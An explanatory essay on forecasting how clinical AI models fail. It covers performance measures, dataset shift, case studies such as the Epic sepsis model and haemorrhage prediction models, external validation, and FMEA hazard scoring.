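# Predicting when and how clinical AI models will fail

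## What counts as failure, and what a forecast of it must say

A clinical AI model is software trained on data, and its output informs patient care. Hospitals and clinics use three broad kinds. Risk scores turn the vital signs, laboratory results and notes in a health record into a probability. On a general ward, the team can use a risk score to list the patients most likely to need intensive care within 24 hours and see them first. Image and signal readers interpret scans and traces, for instance by marking possible pneumonia on a chest X-ray. Language models write text, such as a draft reply to a request for a repeat prescription.

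Clinical AI models often do worse in the hospitals that adopt them than in the studies that supported them, and staff usually discover the decline after it has affected patients. A failure forecast is a prediction, made before a model goes into use, of whom the model will fail, where, when, how and how badly, with the forecaster's degree of confidence. Anyone who makes or judges a forecast needs to decide beforehand what would count as failure, and the answer depends a good deal on the choice of measure.

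### Four measures on ten patients

The table lists ten invented patients on one ward. The label, which is the outcome treated as the truth when scoring the model, is whether the patient went to intensive care within 24 hours. The last column shows the same risks halved.

| Patient | Went to intensive care | Predicted risk | Predicted risk, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 90% | 45% |
| 2 | yes | 80% | 40% |
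| 3 | no | 60% | 30% |
| 4 | yes | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | no | 40% | 20% |
| 6 | yes | 30% | 15% |
| 7 | no | 20% | 10% |
| 8 | no | 10% | 5% |
| 9 | no | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | no | 10% | 5% |

Suppose the ward team reviews every patient with a predicted risk of 40% or more. With the original risks, that means patients 1 to 5. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Here it flags three of the four who went to intensive care, or 75%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here three of five, or 60%. Changing the 40% threshold can change both figures.

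AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a cutoff. Pairing each of the four patients who went to intensive care with each of the six who did not gives 24 pairs. In 21 of them, the patient who went had the higher predicted risk, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.0.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The ten risks add up to four expected transfers, and four happened, so the model is right on average, but this is a lenient test. A stricter test is whether about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have the event. For this test, *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without, so ten patients can only illustrate the idea.

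With the halved risks, the order of the patients is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.875. But the risks now add up to two transfers when four took place, and only patients 1 and 2 reach the 40% line. Sensitivity drops to 50%, while positive predictive value rises to 100%. Someone who looked only at positive predictive value and the AUROC would think the model as good as before or better. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example with a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its risks by 100 does not change the AUROC, but surgeons who followed the model would then withhold advanced surgery even from women at extremely high risk.

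Real models can also rank patients about equally well but differ in calibration. QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham both estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a validation on two million British patients, their AUROCs were 0.771 and 0.776, respectively. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, however, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham would select 206. NICE Framingham overestimates risk, so it would lead to overtreatment despite its marginally higher AUROC.

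A single model's calibration can also worsen over the years while its ranking holds up. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two years of emergency visits to a hospital in Western Australia to predict at triage who would need admission. They then ran it unchanged on the next six years of visits. AUROC went from 0.860 to an average of 0.875. Calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and observed frequencies, rose from 0.012 to 0.047, and the model's estimate of the beds needed each day was off by an average of 7.42 beds. The bed error was close to zero at the start, but it was measured on the training years, which makes the model's initial performance look better than it was. Even allowing for that, a bed manager using the model would have planned badly, although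 its ranking had, if anything, improved.

### Five levels of failure

Any of these measures can be taken over one ward, one group of patients or one month, and a forecaster has to say at which level the failure will appear. The lowest level is a single wrong prediction, which can harm a patient even when the model's average accuracy is high. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts to clinical AI the conferences at which surgeons review bad outcomes. One of its illustrative cases concerns a refill of methotrexate, which can do severe harm if weekly and daily doses are confused. The patient's transferred medication history is incomplete, an outside pill bottle indicates daily doses, and the model's recommendation follows the bottle.

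A model may also serve most patients well and one group badly. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, cite software for diagnosing chest diseases from X-rays that was unreliable for one sex when the training data over-represented the other. An AUROC calculated across all of a hospital's patients can hide this problem. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating models before deployment, argues more generally that single summary scores hide the most important failure modes (distinct ways in which a model or its use goes wrong).

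A model can fail across an entire site. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives the example of a chest X-ray model that has learned to associate a disease with an irrelevant marking on one hospital's films. At a hospital that does not use the marking, the model could repeatedly miss the disease.

A model can also fail by getting worse over time in a place where it used to work well. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four unaltered models in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. One estimated the risk of transfer to intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.82 at validation, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 after that. Over the same periods, its calibration slope went from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71. The slope is 1 when the spread of predicted risks is right, and below 1 when high risks are too high and low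 risks too low. Calibration therefore worsened while the model still ranked patients well. The study has a single author and covers anonymised systems, and outsiders cannot easily check it, but the order of events agrees with the Australian result.

The last level is harm from how staff use a correct output. For example, a patient's ward score might correctly rise at two in the morning on a list that the team doesn't read until eight. The model has made no error, and none of the four measures would register one. Mui and colleagues argue that many events arise this way, from interactions between software, user, workflow and institution, and that the same output can be safe in one workflow and dangerous in another. However, all five of their cases begin with a faulty recommendation, so those cases don't show harm from a correct output.

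### Three kinds of shift

Most explanations of why a model fails at a new site or in a later year start from dataset shift, which is any difference between the data used to build the model and the data it is later applied to. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of the outcome for a given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes.

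The onset of COVID-19 in spring 2020 caused a large dataset shift in hospitals. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, daily alerts from a widely used sepsis model rose by 43% while the hospitals had cut their patient numbers by 35%. This increase does not by itself prove that the model's predictions got worse, because the remaining patients were sicker than those who come in for planned surgery, and some of the additional alerts may have been warranted.

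*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a plan to take a model from a general academic hospital in Boston to another site, possibly a specialist heart centre. Patients there may have higher levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. This is a covariate shift if a given level still carries the same chance of deterioration, because only the mix of patients has changed. The paper adds that predicted risk would then rise without a matching rise in events. But that would mean the same NT-proBNP level carries a lower risk than it did in Boston, which is a concept shift, unless the model was already wrong about such high levels.

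The paper's example of a concept shift is cleaner. Suppose that the heart centre treats patients earlier. Fewer of them will deteriorate from the same physiological state, and a model that learned its risks in Boston will overestimate. The pandemic had an effect of this type as well: Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that it altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and that the University of Michigan had switched its sepsis model off by April 2020. (Usage varies. Williams and colleagues write "concept drift" for the change in a model's performance, whatever its cause.)

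A forecaster can detect a covariate shift from the inputs alone, before outcomes arrive, but generally can't detect a concept shift that way. Even so, a detected covariate shift is weak evidence that a model will fail. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared pairs of intensive-care datasets and found that between 18 and 29 of 48 input features differed strongly in all four of the statistics it examined. Such differences are too common for each one to mean that a model will fail. According to *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, a difference matters mostly when it lies in a direction that affects the model's predictions.

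### What a useful forecast contains

A group of bioengineers at the University of Illinois posed the question in its present form in 2022. Yogatheesan Varatharajah, who led the work, said in *Improving AI Models for Better Patient Care* (Owen, 2022) that his team had developed "diagnostic" measures of the models themselves, "to know when and how they are going to fail". *Evaluating Latent Space Robustness and Uncertainty of EEG-ML Models* (Wagh, Wei and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind his remark, used recordings of brain activity and required that pitfalls be found before deployment and without any outside data.

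A hospital deciding whether to switch a model on needs to know more than when and how it will fail. The table lists six parts of a forecast, with an invented example for the ward score.

| Part | Too vague to use | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Some patients | Patients in their first six hours on the ward |
| Where | Other hospitals | The medical wards of Hospital B |
| When | Over time | In the three months after the laboratory changes its reporting system |
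| Mechanism | Dataset shift | Blood results arrive after the score has run, and the model treats a missing result as normal |
| How severe | Worse performance | Sensitivity at the 40% line falls from 75% to about 50% |
| How certain | May occur | A 70% chance that sensitivity falls below 60% |

Forecasters are most tempted to leave out the mechanism, but it is the most useful part of a forecast. It points to a remedy (running the score again once the results are in) and lets another hospital judge whether the warning applies there. The mechanism in the table is plausible. In Kopanitsa's data, missing inputs and late data were far more closely associated with worsening calibration than changes in patient demographics were, although these associations do not establish a cause.

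"When" can mean a stage of care as well as a date. Yang (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, points out that many models draw on tests, treatments and notes that already reflect a clinician's suspicion. If the ward score is accurate because it uses a test that doctors order once they are worried, its results give little reason to trust it an hour earlier, when nobody is worried yet and help would be most useful.

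Severity has to be in units that someone can weigh. A predicted fall of 0.03 in AUROC is close to useless for this purpose, since no AUROC marks the point at which a model becomes fit for use. Counts of missed cases and false alarms are better, because a decision threshold already puts a price on them. In the ovarian cancer example, surgeons who operate extensively at a 10% risk of malignancy accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient needed. With that ratio in hand, they can work out whether a forecast of two more missed cancers and ten fewer needless operations is bad news. (It is.)

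A forecast should give the probability of failure, because "performance may degrade" can never turn out false and so nobody can learn from it. Probabilities can be checked over many forecasts by the same standard as a risk score, which means that about seven in ten of the failures given a 70% chance should happen.

### Monitoring and external validation

Monitoring measures a model that is already in use, so it finds a failure only after the failure has begun, and may find it late. For the four systems that Kopanitsa followed, the true outcome typically became available one to three days after the prediction for transfers to intensive care, three to 14 days for sepsis, and two to eight weeks for an outpatient diagnosis. Monitoring can detect a rise in missing inputs immediately, but by then staff are already seeing the model's outputs. Formal reporting does not give earlier warning either.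 According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, manufacturers and hospitals in the United States cannot report a covariate shift to MAUDE, the federal database of adverse events with medical devices, because a change in the patient mix is not an adverse event.

External validation comes earlier, and tests the finished model on labelled data from a place or period that its developers did not use. The result is evidence about that place and period, and often only about how well the model ranks patients by risk. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* compares 13 prediction studies, 11 of which reported no calibration. This omission can hide large errors in predicted risk. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, on thyroid cancer, reports an external AUROC near 0.90 but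 a calibration slope of 0.304, with about six events for every ten that the model predicted.

A second dataset may not test what the first one missed. Dockès and colleagues note that if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, they will be scarce in every study, and a model can pass each validation without being tested on them. Results can also vary widely between validations. One kidney-injury model in the review had an AUROC of 0.720 in its own development data, 0.577 in one external cohort and 0.798 in another. A third hospital could not tell from those numbers which result it was likely to get. Forecasting the model's performance there would require explaining why the results in the two external cohorts differed so much and identifying which cohort the hospital's patients resemble.

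## Why good test results have not foretold failures

Developers usually test a clinical AI model on patients whose records they kept out of its training. Ramanathan and Trayanova (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist*, describe a common split, with 70% of the records for training, 20% for tuning and 10% for the final test. A model that has only memorised its training patients will do badly on the last 10%. But all the patients come from the same source. The same doctors ordered their tests, the same staff coded their diagnoses, and their illness was defined in the same way. If a model has learned to rely on one of these local practices, this raises its test score just as it improved its results in training.

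The three models described here all looked good on their developers' data but did badly on a measure that mattered to patients. Each failure had warning signs beforehand, though hospitals could not always see them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical software company, released a model that repeatedly estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from their health record. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

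In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. In 183 of the 843 sepsis cases it caught, the patient had not received timely antibiotics, and an alert could most plausibly have helped these patients.

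Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses. That may be true, but a higher threshold could not have caught any of the missed cases, and the AUROC would still have been 0.63.

The choice of label explains part of the gap between the two sets of results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but Epic had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which the Michigan team thought too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. So Epic may have accurately reported how well its model predicted a billing code, while hospitals took the figure to measure how well it predicted sepsis.

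A different problem came from the model's inputs, which included antibiotic orders. Like the worried doctor's test in the previous section, these orders reflect a suspicion that staff already have. An order raises the patient's score, and if the patient turns out to have sepsis, a test on old records counts the raised score as a correct prediction. A check for information leaked from the future would find nothing wrong, because the order was already in the record when the model ran.

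In an evaluation Yang cites, an early version of the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.62 when the evaluators counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they left out predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The drop doesn't isolate the doctors' contribution, because leaving out those predictions also changes which patients remain and how common sepsis is among them. Still, the 0.47 is more relevant to a hospital that wants a warning before its staff suspect anything.

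Researchers call this problem shortcut learning. A model relies on something that is correlated with the outcome in its training data but will be missing, or will mean something else, where people want to use the model. The marking on one hospital's X-ray films, mentioned in the previous section, is a shortcut in an image. Models are especially likely to use doctors' actions as a shortcut because those actions carry so much information. Yang describes models built on about 42.9 million hospitalisations, using only administrative data and records of what the care team did. Without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, these models came close to published results for models that used the full record.

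Epic could have found much of this without data from any other hospital. It knew that antibiotics were among the inputs and that billing codes were the label, and it could have re-evaluated the model on its own test patients using only predictions made before the first antibiotic order. Hospitals were less able to check because the model was proprietary. They could have asked Epic what the label was and which inputs depended on a doctor's suspicion, but the AUROC alone gave them no reason to ask.

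Epic has since rebuilt the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version, released in November 2022, as trained on each hospital's own data with a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the first version, running in the background on the same patients, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's range fell only to 0.80 to 0.90, so it seems to depend far less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did.

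This result is a little less secure than it looks, for two reasons. Sepsis-3, as the study applied it, counts only patients who had a culture taken and received antibiotics, so it leaves out untreated cases. The hospitals had also already switched on the new model, and its alerts may have prompted some of the orders that the definition requires. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels, which suggests that any such effect was small. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

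### The care-management score that predicted spending

American health systems run care-management programmes, which give extra help to patients with complicated needs. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used score for choosing these patients was steering Black patients away from the programmes. According to *RISED*, the developers had trained the score to predict healthcare spending. People who have trouble getting care spend less on it than equally ill people who don't, and this lowered Black patients' scores.

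In an invented example, two patients each have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One sees several specialists and costs $20,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic, can't easily take time off work and costs $9,000. If the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $15,000, only the first patient gets in. A test that used spending as the label wouldn't reveal this problem, because a model that predicted both costs to the dollar would get a perfect score.

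Testing each group separately would not have helped either, as long as spending remained the label. The real score was calibrated within groups, so its predictions of spending were about right for both Black and white patients. But it underestimated need, which it was not trained to predict.

This failure was the easiest of the three to foresee. The developers knew they were using spending as a stand-in for need, and it is well known that people with poor access to care use less of it. They could have compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score, for example by counting their chronic conditions. *RISED* includes a similar check, which compares a model's predictions with an independent measure of clinical need. The check requires such a measure, and diagnosis counts are imperfect because patients who rarely see a doctor also have fewer diagnoses on record. Laboratory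 results have the same weakness to some degree. Even an imperfect second measure would have been more informative here than a larger test against spending.

Labels that don't record money can have the same problem. Ramanathan and Trayanova point out that the accepted truth in heart-rhythm research is often an expert consensus or a later clinical decision, and that a model trained on labels reflecting an institution's practice will learn that practice. A forecaster can start by writing down what the label records (a payment, a code, a doctor's opinion) and then asking for which patients it differs from what the hospital cares about.

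### The haemorrhage models

In *Machine Learning and Statistical Models to Predict Postpartum Hemorrhage*, Venkatesh, Strauss and colleagues (2020) tried to predict postpartum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after childbirth) when a woman is admitted in labour. They considered 55 risk factors, using records from ten hospitals in the Consortium for Safe Labor, a US research project covering 2002 to 2008. They trained on births up to 2006 and tested on births in 2007 and 2008, which is a better test than a random split. The best AUROC was 0.93.

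Kovacheva and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Hemorrhage*, tested the approach on 87,662 deliveries at eight hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The original model's AUROC was 0.60. A new model, fitted to the local data with the same inputs, reached 0.75 but overestimated the risk. In an earlier test on 5,261 deliveries at a single large referral hospital, the original models reached an AUROC of at most 0.57.

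| Deliveries | Share with haemorrhage | Best AUROC, original models | Best AUROC, refitted locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium hospitals, 2002–2008 | 4.8% | 0.93 | – |
| One referral hospital, 2019–2020 | 25% | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Eight north-eastern hospitals, 2015–2024 | 7.7% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The refitted models help to explain the drop. Refitting lets a model relearn how each input relates to bleeding, so the rise from 0.60 to 0.75 suggests that some of those relationships were different at the eight hospitals. But 0.75 is still far below 0.93. With that set of inputs and that method, a model trained on the hospitals' own patients could not get close to the published figure, and no adjustment of the old model's weights was likely to either. (The 0.75 is itself a result on home ground, and a ninth hospital would be unwise to count on it.)

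Part of the remaining gap may come from the label. All three groups of researchers used a threshold of 1,000 millilitres of blood loss, but staff at the consortium hospitals estimated the loss, while staff at the referral hospital measured it. Ahmadzia, Dzienny and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Learning Models for Prediction of Maternal Hemorrhage and Transfusion* that estimates tend to be too low when a woman bleeds heavily. Measuring the loss would therefore put many more women over the threshold, which probably explains some of the difference between 4.8% and 25%. At the eight hospitals, the researchers also counted any woman who received a transfusion within 24 hours of giving birth. A model trained on one of these definitions and tested on another will lose accuracy even if the women are identical.

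Ahmadzia and colleagues also found signs of a problem within the consortium's data. They built their own models from the records of 185,413 women and reached an AUROC of 0.833. The inputs that contributed most included the step size for increasing the drug oxytocin, the use of drugs to slow contractions, the presence of an anaesthesia nurse and the type of hospital. A further analysis showed that these were specific to certain sites, at least when the outcome was transfusion. Such inputs can indicate which hospital a woman is in, which helps a model predict heavy bleeding if hospitals differ in how often they record it. Because Ahmadzia and colleagues split the women at random, each hospital could contribute to both the training set and the test set, so this information was useful in both. It might not help at a hospital outside the consortium.

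They also filled in missing blood loss values with the median, 350 millilitres, so every woman without a recorded value counted as not having bled heavily unless she received a transfusion. If one hospital often failed to record blood loss, a model could learn to predict low risk for its patients. Venkatesh and colleagues had largely avoided this problem by using only the ten hospitals, out of twelve, that recorded blood loss consistently.

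Differences in coding can similarly worsen a model's performance when it moves to another hospital. *RISED* gives the examples of a diagnosis coded in less detail, a laboratory result in different units and a database query that defines an existing illness slightly differently. In each case the patient is the same but the model receives a different input. Anyone who tests the haemorrhage models elsewhere has to match 55 inputs to the local record system, and a few poor matches could lower the AUROC even if the original model has no flaw. The cause matters little to the hospital, which would have to make the same matches to use the model.

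The developers could have investigated much of this before anyone approached another hospital. Their data came from ten hospitals, so they could have trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this with each hospital held out in turn. That would have shown whether the models depended on which hospital a woman was giving birth in. It would not have shown what happens when a hospital starts measuring blood loss, because all the training data came from before that change. To find that out, someone had to ask the new hospital how it decided that a woman had bled too much.

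### Underspecification

Even a careful developer with a good label can't always tell from test results whether a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose the ward score from the previous section has two simple versions. Version A flags patients who are breathing fast. Version B flags patients for whom a doctor has ordered a lactate test, as doctors often do when they suspect sepsis. Of every 1,000 patients at the home hospital, 100 will need intensive care. Each version flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, so both have a sensitivity of 80%, a positive predictive value of 47% and an AUROC of 0.85.

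Suppose a second hospital, which measures lactate in every patient on arrival, adopts both versions. Version B flags everybody, and its AUROC drops to 0.5. Version A stays at 0.85, provided that fast breathing is equally predictive there. The developers could not have used the original results to choose between them. A bigger test set from the home hospital wouldn't have helped, because the two versions are equally accurate there.

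D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification. The training data and the test score don't determine which of many equally good models the developer ends up with, and those models can behave differently once conditions change. Developers usually see only one of these models, and which one they get can depend on details with no medical meaning, such as the random numbers used to start the training of a neural network. Training may also favour the worse model. Yang cites theory and experiments in which neural networks, under certain conditions, favoured simple features and sometimes ignored complex ones that predicted better. Whether a doctor has ordered the test is an example of a very simple feature.

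The Epic studies can't show how often this happens, because they followed finished models and didn't compare equally good alternatives. The haemorrhage models offer a weak hint. XGBoost was the best machine-learning method in the consortium's data, but plain logistic regression did best at the referral hospital. The best AUROC was only 0.57, though, so the methods differed little in performance.

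Because of underspecification, a high score shows only that a model works well in the setting where it was tested. To choose among models that score well, a forecaster needs other information, such as which inputs depend on local practice or how each model performs when testers deliberately change the conditions.

### What one more hospital can show

The usual response is that developers should test their models at other sites. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short: The Importance of External Validation* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), a commentary on the Michigan results, stresses this in its title, with good reason. External validation exposed the weakness of the first Epic model and of the haemorrhage models. A hospital that had seen an AUROC of 0.63 or 0.60 before switching a model on would have avoided a good deal of trouble.

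External validation can only reveal what differs between the two hospitals. If a second health system had tested the care-management score against its own spending data, the score might well have passed again, because people with poor access to care spend less there too. Doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so a model that relies on those orders can do well at one hospital after another and still give no early warning. Yang therefore argues that external validation does not establish whether a model works on problems that clinicians have not yet recognised.

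Where hospitals do differ, a model's results can vary widely, as they did for the kidney-injury model in the previous section. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first Epic model. The lowest matches the figure Yang cites for predictions made before treatment planning, so the range probably reflects differences in method as well as between hospitals.

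The four health systems in the 2026 study used the same definition of sepsis and the same method, which makes their results easier to compare. The table gives the results for the second Epic model, with each system's alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Encounters with sepsis | Sepsis that began in the emergency department | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
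|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 38.9% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 44.2% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 71.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 60.3% | 35 | 20% |

Each AUROC estimate is precise. Michigan's 95% confidence interval, for example, runs from 0.81 to 0.83. But predicting the AUROC at a fifth health system also requires an estimate of how much systems differ. If the four were a random sample of similar systems, a standard calculation from their average (0.87) and standard deviation (0.046) would give a 95% prediction interval for the fifth from 0.71 to the maximum of 1.0. The calculation is rough, since four is a very small sample and an AUROC can't exceed 1. Data from only one external hospital, however many patients it had, couldn't show how much AUROC varies between hospitals.

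The threshold doesn't transfer well between sites either. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while at Emory a threshold of 37 caught the same share. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold, and using Michigan's threshold at Emory would have caused more false alarms.

Case mix, meaning the kinds of patients a hospital treats, probably explains some of the variation. The model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues note that sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict. The model did worse at the two systems made up only of referral centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports a similar pattern for the first version, which performed worse at hospitals with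 more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. A cancer centre could therefore have predicted a below-average result before running the model. It is harder to say how far below average, because the four systems differ in many ways.

Case mix also affects positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct than at Oregon. In every 1,000 encounters, Oregon had about 64 sepsis cases and MetroHealth 18. Catching 60% of them gives about 38 correct alerts at Oregon and 11 at MetroHealth. Oregon's model also raised about 112 false alarms and MetroHealth's about 39, so roughly one alert in four was correct at Oregon and one in five at MetroHealth. A hospital that knows its own sepsis rate can do this calculation in advance, using figures for sensitivity and false alarms from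 elsewhere, and see how the result changes if those figures turn out worse.

This model's usefulness also depends on how quickly a hospital's laboratory returns blood counts. Epic advises against relying on the model's predictions in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. The AUROC of 0.82 therefore leaves out almost a third of the patients Michigan would have wanted the model to find. Any hospital can look up its laboratory's speed and estimate how many patients the model will be unable to help.

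Even the ranking of the four systems depends on what the researchers count as a case. In the table's AUROCs, each encounter is one case. When Wong and colleagues instead scored each prediction against whether sepsis occurred at any later point in the stay, Emory's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.76, below Oregon's 0.79. External validations from different papers are comparable only if the researchers counted the same thing.

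Test results from one hospital also may not apply to another when each hospital trains the model on its own data. All four systems had tuned the second Epic model to their own patients before using it, so the study in effect evaluated four related models. A fifth hospital would get a version that nobody has tested. Tuning may well explain why the results were so much better than before, but the study can't show this because it didn't include the untuned model.

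Knowing how often clinical AI models lose accuracy at new sites, and by how much, would give forecasters a starting point before they look at any particular model. These figures can't be estimated from the haemorrhage literature. *Artificial intelligence for postpartum hemorrhage*, a 2026 review of 33 studies, found that most were retrospective and came from a single site. Only models tested at other sites can inform such an estimate, and those models may not be typical. Until better figures exist, a hospital has to rely mainly on what it knows about its own patients, labels and laboratory, and on validating the model locally more than once.

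## Listing the ways a model could fail

A hospital that knows its own patients, labels and laboratory still has to use that knowledge to list the specific ways a model could fail. Engineers call this hazard analysis. Radiotherapy departments use it because their machines have many parts that can fail and injure a patient, and several groups have applied it to clinical AI. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the most common method, and 48 of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used it.

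### Scoring failures step by step

In an FMEA, people from several professions draw a map of the whole workflow, for instance from the scan to the treatment. For each step they write down every way it could go wrong, with the causes and the effect on the patient. They then give each cause three scores from 1 to 10. In the version that American medical physicists published for radiotherapy, the scores have these meanings:

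- Occurrence (O) is 1 if the failure happens in fewer than 0.01% of cases and 10 if it happens in more than 5%.
- Severity (S) is 1 for no effect and 10 for a catastrophe.
- Lack of detectability (D) is 1 if staff would almost certainly catch the failure and 10 if they would catch it at most one time in five.

Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number (RPN), which can run from 1 to 1,000. The team adds safeguards against the causes with the highest RPNs, scores everything again, and repeats this until the remaining risk is acceptable. In the first round, the team ignores existing safeguards so that they don't bias the scores.

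In *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024) scored causes of failure in a simple example, where a model marks tumours on a PET/CT scan and physicians interpret the result and decide on treatment. The table gives seven of these causes.

| Step | Cause of failure | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
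| Interpretation | Human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Interpretation | Faulty AI output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| Treatment decision | Insufficient decision support | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Interpretation | Poor reading conditions | 2 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| AI system | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| AI system | Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

A non-robust model handles errors or small changes in its input poorly. It got a 10 for detectability because the clinic knew nothing about the model and had to assume that nobody would notice a missed tumour. Improper input, meaning a scan outside the range the model was built for, got a 3 because Mercolli and colleagues expected the output to look obviously wrong.

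They also drew a fault tree, which starts from the harm and works backwards through everything that could lead to it. In their tree, a faulty output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to notice it. A clinic could therefore strengthen the physicians' review, for example by requiring a second signature. If that lowered D from 10 to 3, the RPN of the non-robust model would fall from 240 to 72. Mercolli and colleagues conclude that a clinic can use even an unreliable model safely.

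This depends on physicians catching the errors that the model makes. Suppose the model misses a tumour in 10% of patients who have one, and physicians reading alone also miss 10%. If the misses are unrelated, both fail in 1% of these patients. If the same faint tumours defeat both, the figure could be as high as 10%, and a second signature from a physician with the same blind spot would help little. (Physicians may also look less carefully once the model has found nothing.)

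### When one score changes

All the scores in the table are judgements, and a small change in one can change the ranking. If the occurrence score of the non-robust model were 2 instead of 3, its RPN would be 160 and it would still come first. At 1, its RPN would be 80 and it would drop to fourth. If the occurrence score of improper input rose from 2 to 3, its RPN would be 45 and it would overtake poor reading conditions.

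Questioning the reasons behind a rating changes the RPN more. The ward score in the first section treated a missing blood result as normal, so it gave a plausible low risk that nobody would have reason to doubt. If improper input is that hard to notice, its D is 10 and its RPN rises from 30 to 100. Its severity is also open to question, because a missed tumour is equally bad whether the input or the model caused it. A severity of 8 raises the RPN to 160, compared with 240 for the other cause.

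An occurrence score of 3 may also be far too low for a clinical AI model. In the Michigan study, the first Epic sepsis model missed sepsis in 4.4% of all hospital stays and raised false alarms in another 16%. The radiotherapy scale gives a 10 to any failure rate above 5%, so a model that is wrong for 6% of patients gets the same score as one that is wrong for 40%.

### Objections to the method

Multiplying the scores is hard to justify mathematically because they are ordinal. They rank failures without measuring the differences between them, so a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 4. On the occurrence scale, the score rises tenfold from one end to the other while the frequency rises at least 500-fold. Very different failures can also get the same product, as when a rare catastrophe (O = 2, S = 10, D = 2) and a constant nuisance (O = 10, S = 2, D = 2) both score 40.

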